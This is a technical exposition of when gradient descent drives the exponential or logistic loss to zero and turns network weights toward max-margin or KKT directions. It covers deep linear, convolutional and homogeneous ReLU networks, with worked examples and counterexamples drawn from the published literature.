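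Training only the last layer is the easy case, because its input features are fixed and no ReLU comes after it. If those features are linearly separable, the lemma for linear models shows that the loss goes to zero, without any assumption about the training run. Soudry and colleagues add that their results also apply to the last layer of a fully trained network if the features below it become fixed and linearly separable after some number of steps. They expect this to hold approximately when the network normalizes the features, as batch normalization does, and exactly when it quantizes them (rounds them to a few possible values). Neither normalization nor quantization makes the features linearly separable, so separability remains an assumption about training.

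### The smallest deep linear network

A deep linear network can compute only linear scores, so its loss can go to zero only on linearly separable data. The loss is still non-convex, as in the earlier examples with a product of two weights. The smallest example has one weight a on top of another weight b. For one example with input 1 and label +1, the exponential loss is exp(−ab), and gradient flow follows

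da/dt = b·exp(−ab), db/dt = a·exp(−ab).

Adding and subtracting these equations gives

d(a+b)/dt = (a+b)·exp(−ab), d(a−b)/dt = −(a−b)·exp(−ab).

The sum a+b moves away from zero and the difference a−b shrinks at the same relative rate, so their product, a² − b², stays constant.

Suppose a+b is nonzero at the start. Because 4ab = (a+b)² − (a−b)², the factor exp(−ab) is at least exp(−(a+b)²/4). If |a+b| stayed bounded, this factor would stay above some positive constant and |a+b| would grow exponentially, which is a contradiction. So |a+b| grows without bound, a−b tends to zero, the score ab tends to infinity, and the loss tends to zero.

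If a = −b, the sum stays at zero while the difference shrinks, so both weights converge to the origin, which is a critical point. From (1, −1), the loss falls from 2.72 toward 1 and never goes lower. The origin is a saddle point because, moving away from it, the loss falls along the line a = b and rises along the line a = −b.

A random start has probability zero of lying exactly on the bad line, and starting close to it only delays convergence. From (1, −0.99), the loss reaches 0.5 at time 5.1, and starting ten times closer to the line adds about 2.3 to that time. Gradient descent with a fixed step η behaves the same way if η < exp(ab) at the start. Each step multiplies a+b by 1 + η·exp(−ab) and a−b by 1 − η·exp(−ab), so the sum grows, the difference shrinks, and exp(−ab) can only fall.

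Larger linear networks have many saddles. Wendin and Altafini (2025), in *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks*, survey squared loss, for which every local minimum is global under standard conditions but there are infinitely many saddle points. Some are strict, meaning the loss curves downward in some direction, as exp(−ab) does at the origin. At a non-strict saddle the loss doesn't curve downward in any direction, and training may slow so much that it ends too early. Three layers are enough to produce a non-strict saddle, since the second derivatives of exp(−abc) all vanish at the origin. With this loss, three weights that start at 0.01 need about 98 units of time to reach 0.5, whereas two weights with loss exp(−ab) need about 4.

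The absence of bad local minima does not guarantee that the loss goes to zero. General theorems show that gradient descent with small steps almost surely avoids strict saddles, so if every saddle is strict and gradient descent converges, it almost surely converges to a local minimum. But on linearly separable data there is no finite minimum to converge to, as Ji and Telgarsky (2018) point out in *Gradient descent aligns the layers of deep linear networks*. The theorems therefore do not show that the loss goes to zero as the weights go to infinity.

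### Theorems that assume the loss goes to zero

Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks*, leave that question aside and ask which global minimum gradient descent approaches. For a fully connected linear network of any depth, with one output and the exponential loss, their Theorem 1 has these premises about the run:

- The training loss goes to zero.
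- The weights converge in direction, and the resulting linear predictor has a positive margin.
- The gradient of the loss with respect to that predictor converges in direction.

The predictor's direction then converges to the max-margin direction, as it does for a single layer. The theorem holds for almost all linearly separable datasets, almost all starting points and any bounded sequence of step sizes. But steps that make a run overshoot and diverge violate the premise about the loss. In the two-weight example, gradient flow satisfies all the premises from every start with a+b ≠ 0. On the line a = −b, the loss converges to 1, so the theorem does not apply.

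Nacson and colleagues keep the same premises and extend the theorem to more loss functions. Their Theorem 2 requires a strictly decreasing loss whose slope eventually vanishes faster than any power of 1/u, together with conditions that make the tail convex and keep it from oscillating. The logistic loss meets these requirements. Gunasekar and colleagues expected their result to hold for the logistic loss but proved it only for the exponential loss.

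Nacson and colleagues also calculate how depth affects the speed, under the further condition that the support vectors, the examples nearest the boundary, span the data. For the exponential loss, the gap between the normalized margin and its maximum shrinks like 1/g(t), where g solves

dg/dt = exp(−g)·g^(2−2/L)

for L layers. With one layer, g is log t. With more, it is roughly log t + (2−2/L)·log log t, so even infinite depth changes only the smaller term. The two-weight example shows where the extra factor comes from. The score ab grows at the rate (a² + b²)·exp(−ab), which is close to 2ab·exp(−ab) once a and b are nearly equal. Nacson and colleagues call the weak effect of depth somewhat surprising, and note that the theorem takes for granted that the loss goes to zero. Vanishing or exploding gradients, the usual trouble with depth, could prevent that.

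### A condition on the starting point

Ji and Telgarsky prove that the loss goes to zero. They assume linearly separable data and a loss function whose slope is continuous and negative, and which rises to infinity for very negative scores and falls to zero for very positive ones. Their condition on the starting weights W(0) is

∇R(W(0)) ≠ 0 and R(W(0)) ≤ ℓ(0),

where R is the average loss over the examples. The starting point must not be a critical point, and its loss must be no higher than that of a network that always outputs zero. Gradient flow then drives the loss to zero and the size of every layer to infinity. Convexity of ℓ plays no part, so the theorem also covers the mixed logistic and sigmoid loss from earlier. It excludes the sigmoid loss alone, which levels off at 1.

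The proof has the same ingredients as the two-weight example. The loss falls at once from its starting value, so it soon stays at least a fixed amount below ℓ(0). This keeps the weights away from saddles where the product of the layers is zero, since the loss there equals ℓ(0). The length of the gradient then has a positive lower bound within any bounded region. The squared length of the gradient, added up over time, is at most the starting loss, so the weights must eventually leave every bounded region.

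It remains to show that all layers grow and that their product grows with them. In place of a² − b², the matrix

W_{k+1}ᵀW_{k+1} − W_kW_kᵀ

stays constant for each pair of neighbouring layers, so the squared sizes of any two layers always differ by the same amount. If one layer grows without bound, they all do. The same identity forces each large layer to approach a matrix of rank one, meaning that it responds to a single direction in its input, and that direction lines up with the output of the layer below. Large layers therefore cannot cancel each other in the product. If the loss stayed above some positive level, the large product would make the gradient large as well, and the squared gradients would add up to more than the starting loss.

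The condition on the start is sufficient but not necessary, as the two-weight example shows.

| Start (a, b) | Starting loss | Condition holds? | Limit of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | 0.61 | Yes | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | Yes | 0 |
| (1, −0.5) | 1.65 | No | 0 |
| (1, −1) | 2.72 | No | 1 |
| (0, 0) | 1 | No, the gradient is zero | 1 |

Ji and Telgarsky use the bad line a = −b, with vectors in place of single weights, to show that the theorem fails without a limit on the starting loss. A start with the first layer at zero and a nonzero product of the other layers always meets their condition. An ordinary random start meets it less reliably. Flipping the signs in one layer flips the sign of every score, and for a convex loss, the average of the losses before and after the flip is at least ℓ(0). If the original and flipped starts are equally likely, the condition fails about half the time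 or more, apart from ties, although many of those runs would still succeed.

For gradient descent with finite steps, Ji and Telgarsky also require that the slope of the loss function be bounded and change at a bounded rate, as it does for the logistic loss. They shrink the step as the weights grow. When no layer is larger than R, the step size is at most 1/(2L²R^(2L−2)(β+G)), where G bounds the slope of the loss and β its rate of change. For the logistic loss, G = 1 and β = 1/4, so at R = 10 the step is at most 0.001 with two layers and 0.0000044 with three. Their guarantee does not cover a constant step, because the weights eventually grow until the step exceeds this bound. Ji and Telgarsky list practical step sizes as an open problem.

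Results for stochastic gradient descent (SGD) are weaker. Nguegnang, Bah and colleagues (2026) prove in *Convergence of stochastic gradient descent for learning linear neural networks* that SGD almost surely converges to the set of critical points, which can include saddles. They regularize the squared loss, which keeps the weights bounded.

Ji and Telgarsky (2018) also show that, for the exponential and logistic losses and almost all data, the predictor turns toward the max-margin direction if the support vectors span the whole space. Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, remove the condition on the support vectors. They start gradient flow where the summed loss is below ℓ(0), so the network already classifies every example correctly, and prove that the weights and the gradients converge in direction.

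Under the 2018 theorem, the loss converges to zero, so it eventually falls below the level the 2020 theorem requires. Together, the two theorems imply that, for gradient flow with the exponential or logistic loss, the three premises of Gunasekar and colleagues follow from the condition on the starting point. This argument does not cover gradient descent with a fixed step.

### Why convolutional linear networks reach a different limit

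A convolutional layer applies one short list of weights, a filter, to shifted copies of its input. Gunasekar and colleagues study linear networks whose filters are as long as the input and wrap around at its end, with a fully connected last layer. These networks can represent every linear predictor, as fully connected ones can. But under the premises of Theorem 1, together with a condition on step sizes and a technical condition that certain phases converge, the limit is generally not the max-margin direction.

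Under their premises, gradient descent favours small weights relative to the scores, so the limit depends on how large the weights must be to produce a given predictor β. In a fully connected network with L layers, the smallest possible sum of squared weights is L·‖β‖^(2/L). This sum depends only on the length of β and grows with it, so among predictors that give every example a score of at least 1, the one that needs the smallest weights is also the shortest, as with a single layer.

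Convolution changes the penalty because it acts separately on each frequency. The Fourier transform rewrites a list of numbers as a combination of waves, and each layer of the network multiplies each wave by its own weight. With two layers, the coefficient of β at one frequency is a product pq, and the smallest p² + q² can be for a given product is 2|pq|. The total penalty is therefore twice the sum of the coefficients' sizes, which favours predictors that use few frequencies. With L > 2 layers, the penalty adds up the sizes raised to the power 2/L, which favours such predictors more strongly. Minimizing this penalty is no longer a convex problem, and Gunasekar and colleagues prove convergence only to a point that satisfies the problem's first-order conditions.

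Suppose the only training example has input (2, 1) and label +1. The shortest predictor that gives it a score of 1 is (0.4, 0.2), which points along the input and has length 0.447. The Fourier coefficients of a pair (x₁, x₂) are (x₁+x₂)/√2 and (x₁−x₂)/√2, so this predictor's coefficients add up to 0.566. The predictor (1/3, 1/3) also gives a score of 1. It is slightly longer, at 0.471, but uses only the first frequency, so its coefficients add up to 0.471. A fully connected network turns toward (2, 1), and a two-layer convolutional network toward (1, 1).

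Gradient flow reaches this limit because the predictor's coefficient grows faster at the first frequency than at the second. The two weights at each frequency behave like a and b in the exp(−ab) problem, and their sum grows at a relative rate proportional to the input's coefficient at that frequency. This rate is three times as large at the first frequency as at the second, so the predictor's second coefficient grows only like the cube root of its first, and the second coefficient's share tends to zero.

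The share falls slowly, and the starting weights matter in the meantime. Suppose the last layer starts at zero and both Fourier coefficients of the filter start at α. When the exponential loss has fallen to 10⁻¹⁰, the ratio of the predictor's second coefficient to its first is as follows.

| Starting scale α | Ratio at loss 10⁻¹⁰ |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0002 |
| 1 | 0.076 |
| 10 | 0.33 |

The limiting ratio is zero in every row, but with α = 10 the predictor still points almost exactly along the input, where the ratio is 1/3. Vardi describes the same effect for networks with diagonal weight matrices, which multiply each input coordinate separately. Training these networks favours the ordinary max-margin direction if the starting weights are large relative to the accuracy reached.

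In practice, filters are much shorter than the input, a case that Gunasekar and colleagues leave open. In experiments in *Inductive Bias of Multi-Channel Linear Convolutional Networks with Bounded Weight Norm* (2021), gradient descent produced predictors with no frequency sparsity when the filters were 1×1, some when they were 3×3, and a lot when they were as wide as the image. With several outputs, even fully connected linear networks may converge to a different limit than a single layer does. Gunasekar and colleagues infer from related work that two layers then favour a small sum of singular values of the predictor matrix, whereas one layer favours a small sum of squared entries.

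## Homogeneous networks after the training data are fitted

The proof for a linear model relies on a separating vector w*. Moving the weights in that direction raises every correct-label score, whatever the current weights are. A network with ReLUs between its layers usually has no such direction. But if the network is homogeneous and already fits the training data, its own weights can take the place of w*, because scaling them up raises every correct-label score. Lyu and Li used this in 2019 to prove that the loss goes to zero once it has fallen below a certain threshold. Nacson and colleagues assumed that the loss goes to zero in their paper on lexicographic margins, published the same year.

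### Homogeneity and Euler's identity

A network with weights θ is homogeneous of order L if, for every positive number c,

f(cθ; x) = c^L f(θ; x).

The smallest ReLU network of this kind has one weight v on top of one neuron, f = v·max(wx, 0). Doubling both weights multiplies the output by 2², so L is 2. Deep fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks are also homogeneous if they have no bias terms. A bias in the first layer keeps the network homogeneous because it is a weight on a constant input. A bias in a later layer makes the network non-homogeneous because its contribution grows with a lower power of c than the rest of the output. If training leaves some layers fixed, L counts only the trained ones.

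Differentiating both sides of the definition with respect to c and setting c = 1 gives Euler's identity:

θ·∇f(θ; x) = L f(θ; x).

In the small example with wx positive, the gradient is wx for v and vx for w, so the inner product of the weights and the gradient is vwx + wvx, twice the output. The correct-label score u = y·f obeys the same identity. The gradient doesn't exist at weights where the input to a ReLU is zero, so Lyu and Li use Clarke's subdifferential there, which contains the limits of the gradients at nearby weights and all averages of those limits. Euler's identity holds for every element of this set.

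### A theorem that starts from zero loss

Theorem 2 of Nacson and colleagues concerns gradient descent on a homogeneous network with the exponential loss. It has these premises:

- The network's outputs are twice continuously differentiable in the weights.
- The training loss goes to zero, or as the paper puts it, "we converge to a global minimizer".
- The weights converge in direction.
- Each example's share of the total loss converges.
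- At the limiting direction, the gradients of the support examples' scores are linearly independent. The support examples are those with the smallest score.

The limiting direction of the weights, suitably rescaled, is a KKT point of the problem of finding the shortest weight vector that gives every example a score of at least 1. For a homogeneous network, this problem amounts to maximizing the normalized margin. At a KKT point, the weights equal a sum of the score gradients ∇u_n with non-negative coefficients, and only examples with a score of exactly 1 can have a positive coefficient.

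In the proof, each gradient step moves the weights along the sum of the ∇u_n, weighted by exp(−u_n). As the weights grow, the gaps between the scores grow too, so if an example's score stays a fixed fraction above the smallest, its share of the sum shrinks to zero. The steps therefore turn toward a non-negative combination of the support examples' gradients, which linear independence ensures is not zero. Because the weights are the sum of these steps and grow without bound, they converge to the same direction as the steps, which is the KKT condition.

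The statement as printed is false. It requires the limiting direction to attain the largest margin of any unit vector, which would make every limit a global optimum. Suppose f = max(w₁, 0)³ + 2·max(w₂, 0)³, with a single example labelled +1, and training starts at (1, −1). All the premises hold. The second weight never moves and the first grows without bound, so the direction tends to (1, 0), where the score is 1, but the direction (0, 1) has a score of 2. Replacing the largest margin with the limit's own margin repairs both the statement and the proof.

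Theorem 3 compares gradient descent with the weights that have the lowest loss among all weights of a given length ρ, under the added premise that this lowest loss falls strictly to zero as ρ grows. In the limit, the trajectory then meets the first-order condition for this problem too, which is that the weights and the negative gradient point the same way. The lowest-loss weights approach the max-margin direction, whereas gradient descent has only the first-order guarantee. This is because the exponential loss lies between exp(−m) and N·exp(−m), where m is the margin, so the margin of the lowest-loss weights is within log N of the best possible at length ρ, and this gap vanishes after division by ρ^L.

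### The weights as their own separator

Lyu and Li state four assumptions for gradient flow:

- A1: for every input, the output is a locally Lipschitz function of the weights (its slopes are bounded near any point) and obeys a chain rule. ReLU networks qualify.
- A2: the network is homogeneous of some order L > 0.
- A3: the loss function is exp(−u).
- A4: at some time t₀, the training loss is below 1.

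The training loss is a sum of the positive terms exp(−u_n), so if it is below 1, every term is below 1 and every score u_n is positive. A4 therefore implies that the network fits the data at time t₀.

Since L is now the order of homogeneity, let J = exp(−u₁) + … + exp(−u_N) stand for the training loss. Its negative gradient is the sum of the vectors exp(−u_n)∇u_n. Taking the inner product with θ and applying Euler's identity to each term gives

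θ·(−∇J) = L (u₁exp(−u₁) + … + u_N exp(−u_N)).

No single exp(−u_n) exceeds J, so every score is at least log(1/J), and

θ·(−∇J) ≥ L · J · log(1/J).

The right side is positive whenever J is below 1, so the loss has no critical point there, however deep the network.

The equation before the inequality also shows that the gradient is nonzero at any weights that fit the data, even if J is above 1, because all the u_n are positive there. But while J is above 1, the total loss can fall even as one example becomes misclassified again. This cannot happen once J is below 1, because the loss never rises under gradient flow and a misclassified example alone would contribute at least 1.

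The threshold cannot be higher than 1, as the two-neuron network from the previous section shows. In its run from (1, 1), the example x = −1 keeps a score of zero, so its exponential loss stays at 1. As the other example's score grows, J falls toward 1 but stays above it. J therefore eventually falls below any threshold above 1, even though the run does not reach the global minimum.

### The smoothed margin

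A nonzero gradient is not enough, as the sigmoid loss has shown: training can drift along a plateau forever. With ρ = ‖θ‖, the inequality gives only ‖∇J‖ ≥ L·J·log(1/J)/ρ, and the right side could fade if ρ grew fast enough. Lyu and Li rule this out with a smoothed version of the normalized margin,

γ̃ = log(1/J) / ρ^L.

Because J lies between exp(−m) and N·exp(−m), where m is the margin, the smoothed margin γ̃ is at most the normalized margin m/ρ^L and at most (log N)/ρ^L below it. For the four points in the plane from the first section, the weights (1, 1) have a normalized margin of 1.41 and a smoothed margin of 0.43. At (5, 5) the normalized margin is the same, but the smoothed margin rises to 1.22.

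The exact normalized margin can dip for a while during training, but the smoothed one never falls once J is below 1. To see why, let A = θ·(−∇J). Under gradient flow, J falls at the rate ‖∇J‖² and ρ²/2 rises at the rate A, so

d(log γ̃)/dt = ‖∇J‖² / (J·log(1/J)) − L·A/ρ².

Since A is at least L·J·log(1/J), the first term is at least L‖∇J‖²/A. Since A is at most ρ‖∇J‖, this bound is at least L·A/ρ², the second term. The difference is therefore never negative. It can be zero only if the weights and the negative gradient point the same way, in which case the direction of the weights is not changing.

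Let γ₀ be the value of γ̃ at time t₀. From then on, ρ^L is at most log(1/J)/γ₀, so the weights cannot outrun the scores. Putting this into the bound on the gradient gives

−dJ/dt = ‖∇J‖² ≥ L² γ₀^(2/L) · J² · (log(1/J))^(2−2/L).

In terms of z = 1/J, this reads dz/dt ≥ L² γ₀^(2/L) (log z)^(2−2/L). For L ≥ 1 the right side does not shrink as z grows, so z goes to infinity and the loss goes to zero. The solution also gives the rate: the loss falls at least as fast as a constant times

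1 / (t (log t)^(2−2/L)).

The loss cannot fall faster than that rate by more than a constant factor, because the gradients of the scores grow at most like ρ^(L−1), where ρ is the length of the weights. This length grows like (log t)^(1/L). When L = 1, the loss falls like 1/t, as for a linear model.

The two-weight network with loss exp(−ab) meets the bound with equality if a = b, since the normalized margin γ̃ is then 1/2 and dz/dt = 2 log z, where z is the reciprocal of the loss. A single weight with loss exp(−w) has dz/dt = 1. Both losses start at 0.37 if all weights start at 1.

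| Loss to reach | Time, one weight | Time, two weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 997 | 88 |
| 0.000001 | about 1,000,000 | about 39,300 |

If the two weights start at (1, 0.5), the loss starts at 0.61 and γ̃ at 0.4. Because a² − b² stays constant, γ̃ rises toward 1/2 as the weights grow. If the weights start at (1, −0.5), the loss starts at 1.65, and the theorem applies only once b becomes positive.

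### Why the limit is a KKT point

The same calculation constrains the direction of the weights. Let β be the cosine of the angle between θ and the negative gradient. Dividing the growth rate of log γ̃ by that of log ρ, which is A/ρ², gives

d(log γ̃)/d(log ρ) ≥ L (1/β² − 1).

The smoothed margin cannot exceed the largest normalized margin, so log γ̃ can rise by only a finite amount, while log ρ goes to infinity. The angle between the weights and the negative gradient must therefore come arbitrarily close to zero again and again. When it does, the weights almost equal a multiple of the sum of the exp(−u_n)∇u_n. The terms with the smallest scores dominate this sum, so the weights nearly satisfy the KKT condition.

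Lyu and Li conclude that every limit point of θ/‖θ‖ points in the direction of a KKT point of the margin problem. A limit point is a direction that the weights come arbitrarily close to, arbitrarily late in training. For a linear model, a KKT point has the largest margin, but for a network it need not. Each limit point is also the direction of the solution to a linear hard-margin support vector machine whose inputs are the network's gradients at that limit point.

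They also bound how long an approximate KKT point can take to appear. Reaching accuracy ε may require log ρ to grow by an amount proportional to 1/ε². This guarantee is very weak because ρ grows so slowly. In the two-weight example with a = b, log ρ increases by only 1 while the loss falls from 10⁻³ to about 10⁻²².

The theorems extend to other losses with exponential or similar tails, such as exp(−u³). For the logistic loss, the threshold on the summed loss is log 2, about 0.69, and the smoothed margin becomes −log(exp(J) − 1)/ρ^L. The same threshold applies to cross-entropy, where an example's score is defined as the output for its correct class minus the highest output for any other class.

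Short statements of the theorem sometimes give the threshold imprecisely. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (2026) requires a loss below 1/n, where n is the number of examples, for both the exponential and the logistic loss. If the loss is an average over the examples, this threshold is correct for the exponential loss but slightly too high for the logistic loss. An example with a score of −0.5 is misclassified but has a logistic loss of 0.974, so the average can be below 1/n while the network misclassifies an example. The correct bound on the average logistic loss is 0.69/n. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, that is about 0.000014 per image, and whether training reaches that loss is a separate question.

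The table sets the premises of the two papers side by side.

| | Nacson and colleagues, Theorem 2 | Lyu and Li, gradient flow | Lyu and Li, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Homogeneous, twice differentiable | Homogeneous, ReLU allowed | Homogeneous, twice differentiable away from θ = 0 |
| Loss goes to zero | Assumed | Proved from a loss below the threshold | Proved from a loss below the threshold |
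| Direction of the weights converges | Assumed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Shares of the loss converge | Assumed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Support gradients linearly independent | Assumed | Not needed | Not needed |

The last row also relies on Euler's identity, by which the inner product of each support gradient with θ is L times a positive score. A non-negative combination of support gradients therefore can't vanish unless all its coefficients are zero. Nacson's proof instead uses linear independence to keep the combination from vanishing.

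### Finite steps and the trouble with ReLU

For gradient descent, Lyu and Li replace A1 with a stronger condition, S1, that the outputs are twice continuously differentiable everywhere except at θ = 0. Another condition, S5, says that the step sizes must add up to infinity and that each must stay below a limit that depends on the current loss. As the loss falls, this limit eventually grows like

1 / (J (log(1/J))^(3−2/L)),

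so a small enough constant step satisfies it for the whole run.

A constant step size works because the curvature of the loss shrinks as the loss does. The second derivatives of J are at most a constant times J·ρ^(2L−2), which goes to zero with J because ρ^L is only of order log(1/J). In the two-weight example with a = b, the largest curvature is (2u − 1)·exp(−u) for scores u ≥ 1. It falls from 0.37 at u = 1 to 0.061 at u = 5 and 0.0009 at u = 10, even though the weights keep growing.

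γ̃ may fall slightly when the steps are finite, so Lyu and Li define a slightly smaller quantity that rises more slowly than γ̃, to allow for the discretization error. They show that this quantity never falls and that its ratio to the normalized margin tends to 1. The loss falls at the same rate as before, with t replaced by the sum of the step sizes.

Lyu and Li's theorem helps with the deep linear networks of the previous section, whose outputs are polynomials in the weights and therefore satisfy S1. Ji and Telgarsky's 2018 theorem covers gradient descent only if the steps shrink as the weights grow. With the exponential loss, gradient flow from initial weights that meet their condition gets below the threshold in finite time. Gradient descent with a small enough constant step follows the flow closely up to that time, and the loss then converges to zero by Lyu and Li's theorem. How small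 the step must be depends on the initial weights.

Ordinary ReLU networks violate S1 because the slope of a ReLU jumps at zero, though a ReLU raised to a power greater than 2 is smooth enough. The proof relies on an inequality showing that a small step lowers the loss by nearly η‖∇J‖². For functions with kinks, Lyu and Li write, "no such inequality is known in the optimization literature".

The three-weight network of Nguyen and colleagues, max(wx + b, 0) + max(−wx + b, 0) + g, shows how the inequality fails. It is homogeneous of order 1 and has a kink at b = 0 for the middle example, x = 0. At (w, b, g) = (3, 0, −1), the outer examples have scores of 2 and the middle one has a score of 1, so the exponential loss is 0.639, below the threshold. Standard software sets the slope of a ReLU at zero to 0, so the middle example contributes nothing to the gradient for b, and the outer examples make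 the step increase b. That increase lowers the middle score by twice as much. A step with η = 0.1 raises the loss to 0.643, and smaller steps also raise it, by about 0.043η.

Gradient flow avoids this problem because it pushes b up when b is negative and down when b is positive, so it moves along b = 0 while the loss falls. Gradient descent instead keeps crossing the kink at b = 0.

Nguyen and colleagues give conditions on the initial weights and step size under which gradient descent on this network, despite the hopping, converges in direction to (2, 0, −1), the weights that give all three examples a score of 1. The product of the loss and the number of steps tends to 5/η, where 5 is the squared length of those weights. Their proof uses the geometry of this particular network.

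Schechtman and Schreuder (2025) prove a more general result in *The late-stage training dynamics of (stochastic) subgradient descent on homogeneous neural networks*. It covers stochastic gradient descent with a constant step on ReLU-type networks without biases, for the exponential and logistic losses. They treat the normalized weights as a discretized version of a flow that increases the normalized margin, and they prove that these weights converge to the set of the margin's critical points. They assume that, late in training, the network classifies the data correctly with a positive normalized margin, so their theorem, too, applies only after the data are fitted.

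### Whether the direction settles

Lyu and Li prove that every limit point is a KKT point, but not that there is only one. Their inequality bounds the integral of the squared turning speed over s = log ρ, which still allows the direction to keep turning forever. For example, if the turning speed is 1/s, the integral of its square is finite as s grows, but the total distance covered is infinite.

They give an example in which this happens, built from the "Mexican hat", a known counterexample in optimization. It has three weights, and every training example has the score

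u = ρ^L (1 − h).

Here h is the height of the hat at the point obtained by dropping the third coordinate of θ/ρ. If this point has distance r < 1 from the centre and angle φ, the height is

h = exp(−1/(1−r²)) · (1 − C(r)·sin(φ − 1/(1−r²))),

with C(r) = 4r⁴/(4r⁴ + (1−r²)⁴). At the rim, r = 1, the height is zero.

Suppose gradient flow starts at a point with φ = 1/(1−r²). A direct calculation shows that this relation persists, so the path is a spiral along which r tends to 1 and the angle φ goes to infinity. At r = 0.99, φ is about 50 radians, or eight full turns, and at r = 0.999 it is about 500 radians, or eighty turns. The loss goes to zero and the normalized margin approaches its maximum of 1, but the direction of the weights keeps circling the rim. The score function is smooth away from the origin, so smoothness and homogeneity do not guarantee that the direction converges, which Nacson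 and colleagues assume.

Ji and Telgarsky (2020) rule out such spirals by requiring the network's output to be definable in an o-minimal structure, a notion from logic that excludes infinite oscillation. On the number line, a definable set consists of finitely many points and intervals, so a definable function of one variable cannot cross zero infinitely often, whereas the sine in the Mexican hat does as r approaches 1. Alex Wilkie proved in 1996 that one such structure contains both the polynomials and the exponential function. Sums, products, maxima and compositions of definable functions are also definable, so networks with linear, convolutional, ReLU and max-pooling layers satisfy the condition.

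If gradient flow trains a homogeneous definable network with the exponential or logistic loss, and the loss starts below the threshold of Lyu and Li, then the path traced by θ/‖θ‖ has finite length, so the direction converges. The proof bounds this length by a constant times the drop in an increasing function of the gap between the smoothed margin and its limit, which is finite at the start. As a corollary, the normalized score of every training example converges.

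Lyu and Li's argument shows only that the angle between the weights and the negative gradient is small at certain times. Ji and Telgarsky also prove that this angle tends to zero if the gradients of the scores are locally Lipschitz, which again excludes the plain ReLU. They do not need definability if the scores are twice differentiable. In the Mexican-hat example, therefore, the negative gradient lines up with the weights even though both keep circling.

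Their proofs cover only gradient flow, and they list gradient descent and its stochastic variant as open problems. Their experiments used stochastic gradient descent with minibatches of 512 on CIFAR-10. For a version of the image classifier AlexNet without bias terms, which is homogeneous of order 5, the normalized scores of individual images levelled off as training continued long after the network had fitted the data. The same happened with an unmodified DenseNet, which the theorem does not cover because it has biases and skip connections.

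## Stationary points of the margin problem and true maximum margin

Once a homogeneous network has fitted its training data, gradient flow drives the exponential or logistic loss to zero and turns the weights toward a KKT point of the margin problem. For a linear model, that point has the largest normalized margin, because the constraints y(w·x) ≥ 1 are linear in the weights and the problem is convex. In a network, products of weights make both the constraints and the loss non-convex.

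Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021), in *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks*, compare reaching a KKT point to reaching a point of zero gradient in ordinary minimization, which need not be a global or even a local minimum. So the loss can go to zero, its global minimum, while the normalized margin stays well below its maximum. This can happen even though the smoothed margin rises steadily, because, as *Flavors of Margin* (2024) points out, a rising margin alone implies nothing about the value at which it levels off.

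### A neuron that never switches on

The main counterexample of Vardi and colleagues is a ReLU network with two hidden neurons,

f(x) = v₁·max(w₁·x, 0) + v₂·max(w₂·x, 0),

and two examples, (1, 1/4) and (−1, 1/4), both with label +1. Suppose that the first neuron starts on for both examples, with v₁ > 0, and the second starts off for both. The second neuron then has a zero gradient and keeps its starting weights forever. The first neuron has to serve two inputs that lie almost opposite each other, so gradient flow turns it toward (0, 1), which treats them equally. Vardi and colleagues prove that the loss goes to zero from any such start. Since the first neuron's weights grow without bound, the second neuron's share of the total length vanishes, and the weights converge in direction to

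w₁ = (0, 2), v₁ = 2, w₂ = (0, 0), v₂ = 0.

These weights give both examples a score of 1. Their squared length is 8, so the normalized margin is 1/8 = 0.125.

A network that points one neuron at each example does better. Its weights need a squared length of only 16/√17, about 3.88, to give both examples a score of 1, so its normalized margin is √17/16, about 0.258. A technique from *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (2023) confirms that this is the maximum. The smaller score is at most the average, so it is enough to bound the average. The two activations of a neuron that is on for one example sum to at most ‖w‖·√17/4, and those of a neuron that is on for both sum to at most ‖w‖/2. Since |v|·‖w‖ is at most (v² + ‖w‖²)/2, the average score is at most √17/16 times the squared length of all the weights.

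The limit of gradient flow is not even a local optimum. For small ε, the weights

w₁ = (ε/2, 2 − 2ε), v₁ = 2, w₂ = (−√(2ε), 0), v₂ = √(2ε)

also give both examples a score of 1, and their squared length is 8 − 4ε + 17ε²/4. At ε = 0.1 this is 7.64. The improvement needs the second neuron to be on for the second example, and in the actual run it stays off.

Vardi and colleagues note that these starting conditions have a constant positive probability under standard random initialization. If all the weights start as independent Gaussians of equal variance, a neuron is on for both examples with probability 0.078 and off for both with the same probability. Counting either neuron in either role, about 0.6% of starts meet the conditions. If 1/4 is replaced by a smaller number a, the best margin exceeds the limit's margin by a factor of √(1+a²)/(2a), which grows without bound as a shrinks. The factor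 is 2.06 at a = 1/4 and 50 at a = 0.01, but at a = 0.01 only about one start in 100,000 meets the conditions.

### What each architecture guarantees

The positive results of Vardi and colleagues mostly come from a change of variables. In a two-layer linear network, a neuron affects the score only through the product u = v·w, and the smallest weights with that product have squared length 2‖u‖. The margin problem then becomes the convex problem of minimizing the sum of the lengths ‖u‖ under linear constraints. A KKT point of the original problem is also a KKT point of the convex problem, provided that no neuron has zero weights. For a neuron with zero weights, the original KKT conditions reduce to 0 = 0 whatever the data, so they hold even if using the neuron would allow a smaller total norm.

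A diagonal linear network, in which each input coordinate has its own pair of weights, shows that a stationary point of the margin problem need not have the maximum margin. Its score is a₁b₁x₁ + a₂b₂x₂. If the only example is (1, 2), labelled +1, and gradient descent starts at a = b = (1, 0), the second pair of weights stays at zero. The limit has a normalized margin of 1/2, whereas putting all the weight on the second coordinate gives 1.

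This failure requires weights that are exactly zero. If a₂ and b₂ start at 0.1, the second pair grows at twice the relative rate of the first and eventually dominates, so the limit has the maximum margin. But the two pairs become equal only when the score reaches 300, where the exponential loss is about 10⁻¹³⁰. When the loss reaches 10⁻¹⁰, the normalized margin is still 0.57.

The table lists the guarantees for networks without biases trained by gradient flow, once the loss is below Lyu and Li's threshold. Vardi and colleagues give this threshold as 1 for both losses, which is too high for the logistic loss. "No sharing" means that no two connections use the same weight, unlike in a convolutional layer.

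| Network | Extra condition on the limit | The limit is |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected linear, any depth | None | A global optimum |
| Two-layer linear, no sharing | None | Possibly not even a local optimum |
| Two-layer linear, no sharing | No neuron has zero weights | A global optimum |
| Two-layer fully connected ReLU | No neuron has zero weights | Possibly not even a local optimum |
| Two-layer ReLU, no sharing | Every neuron has a nonzero input on every example | A local optimum, possibly not global |
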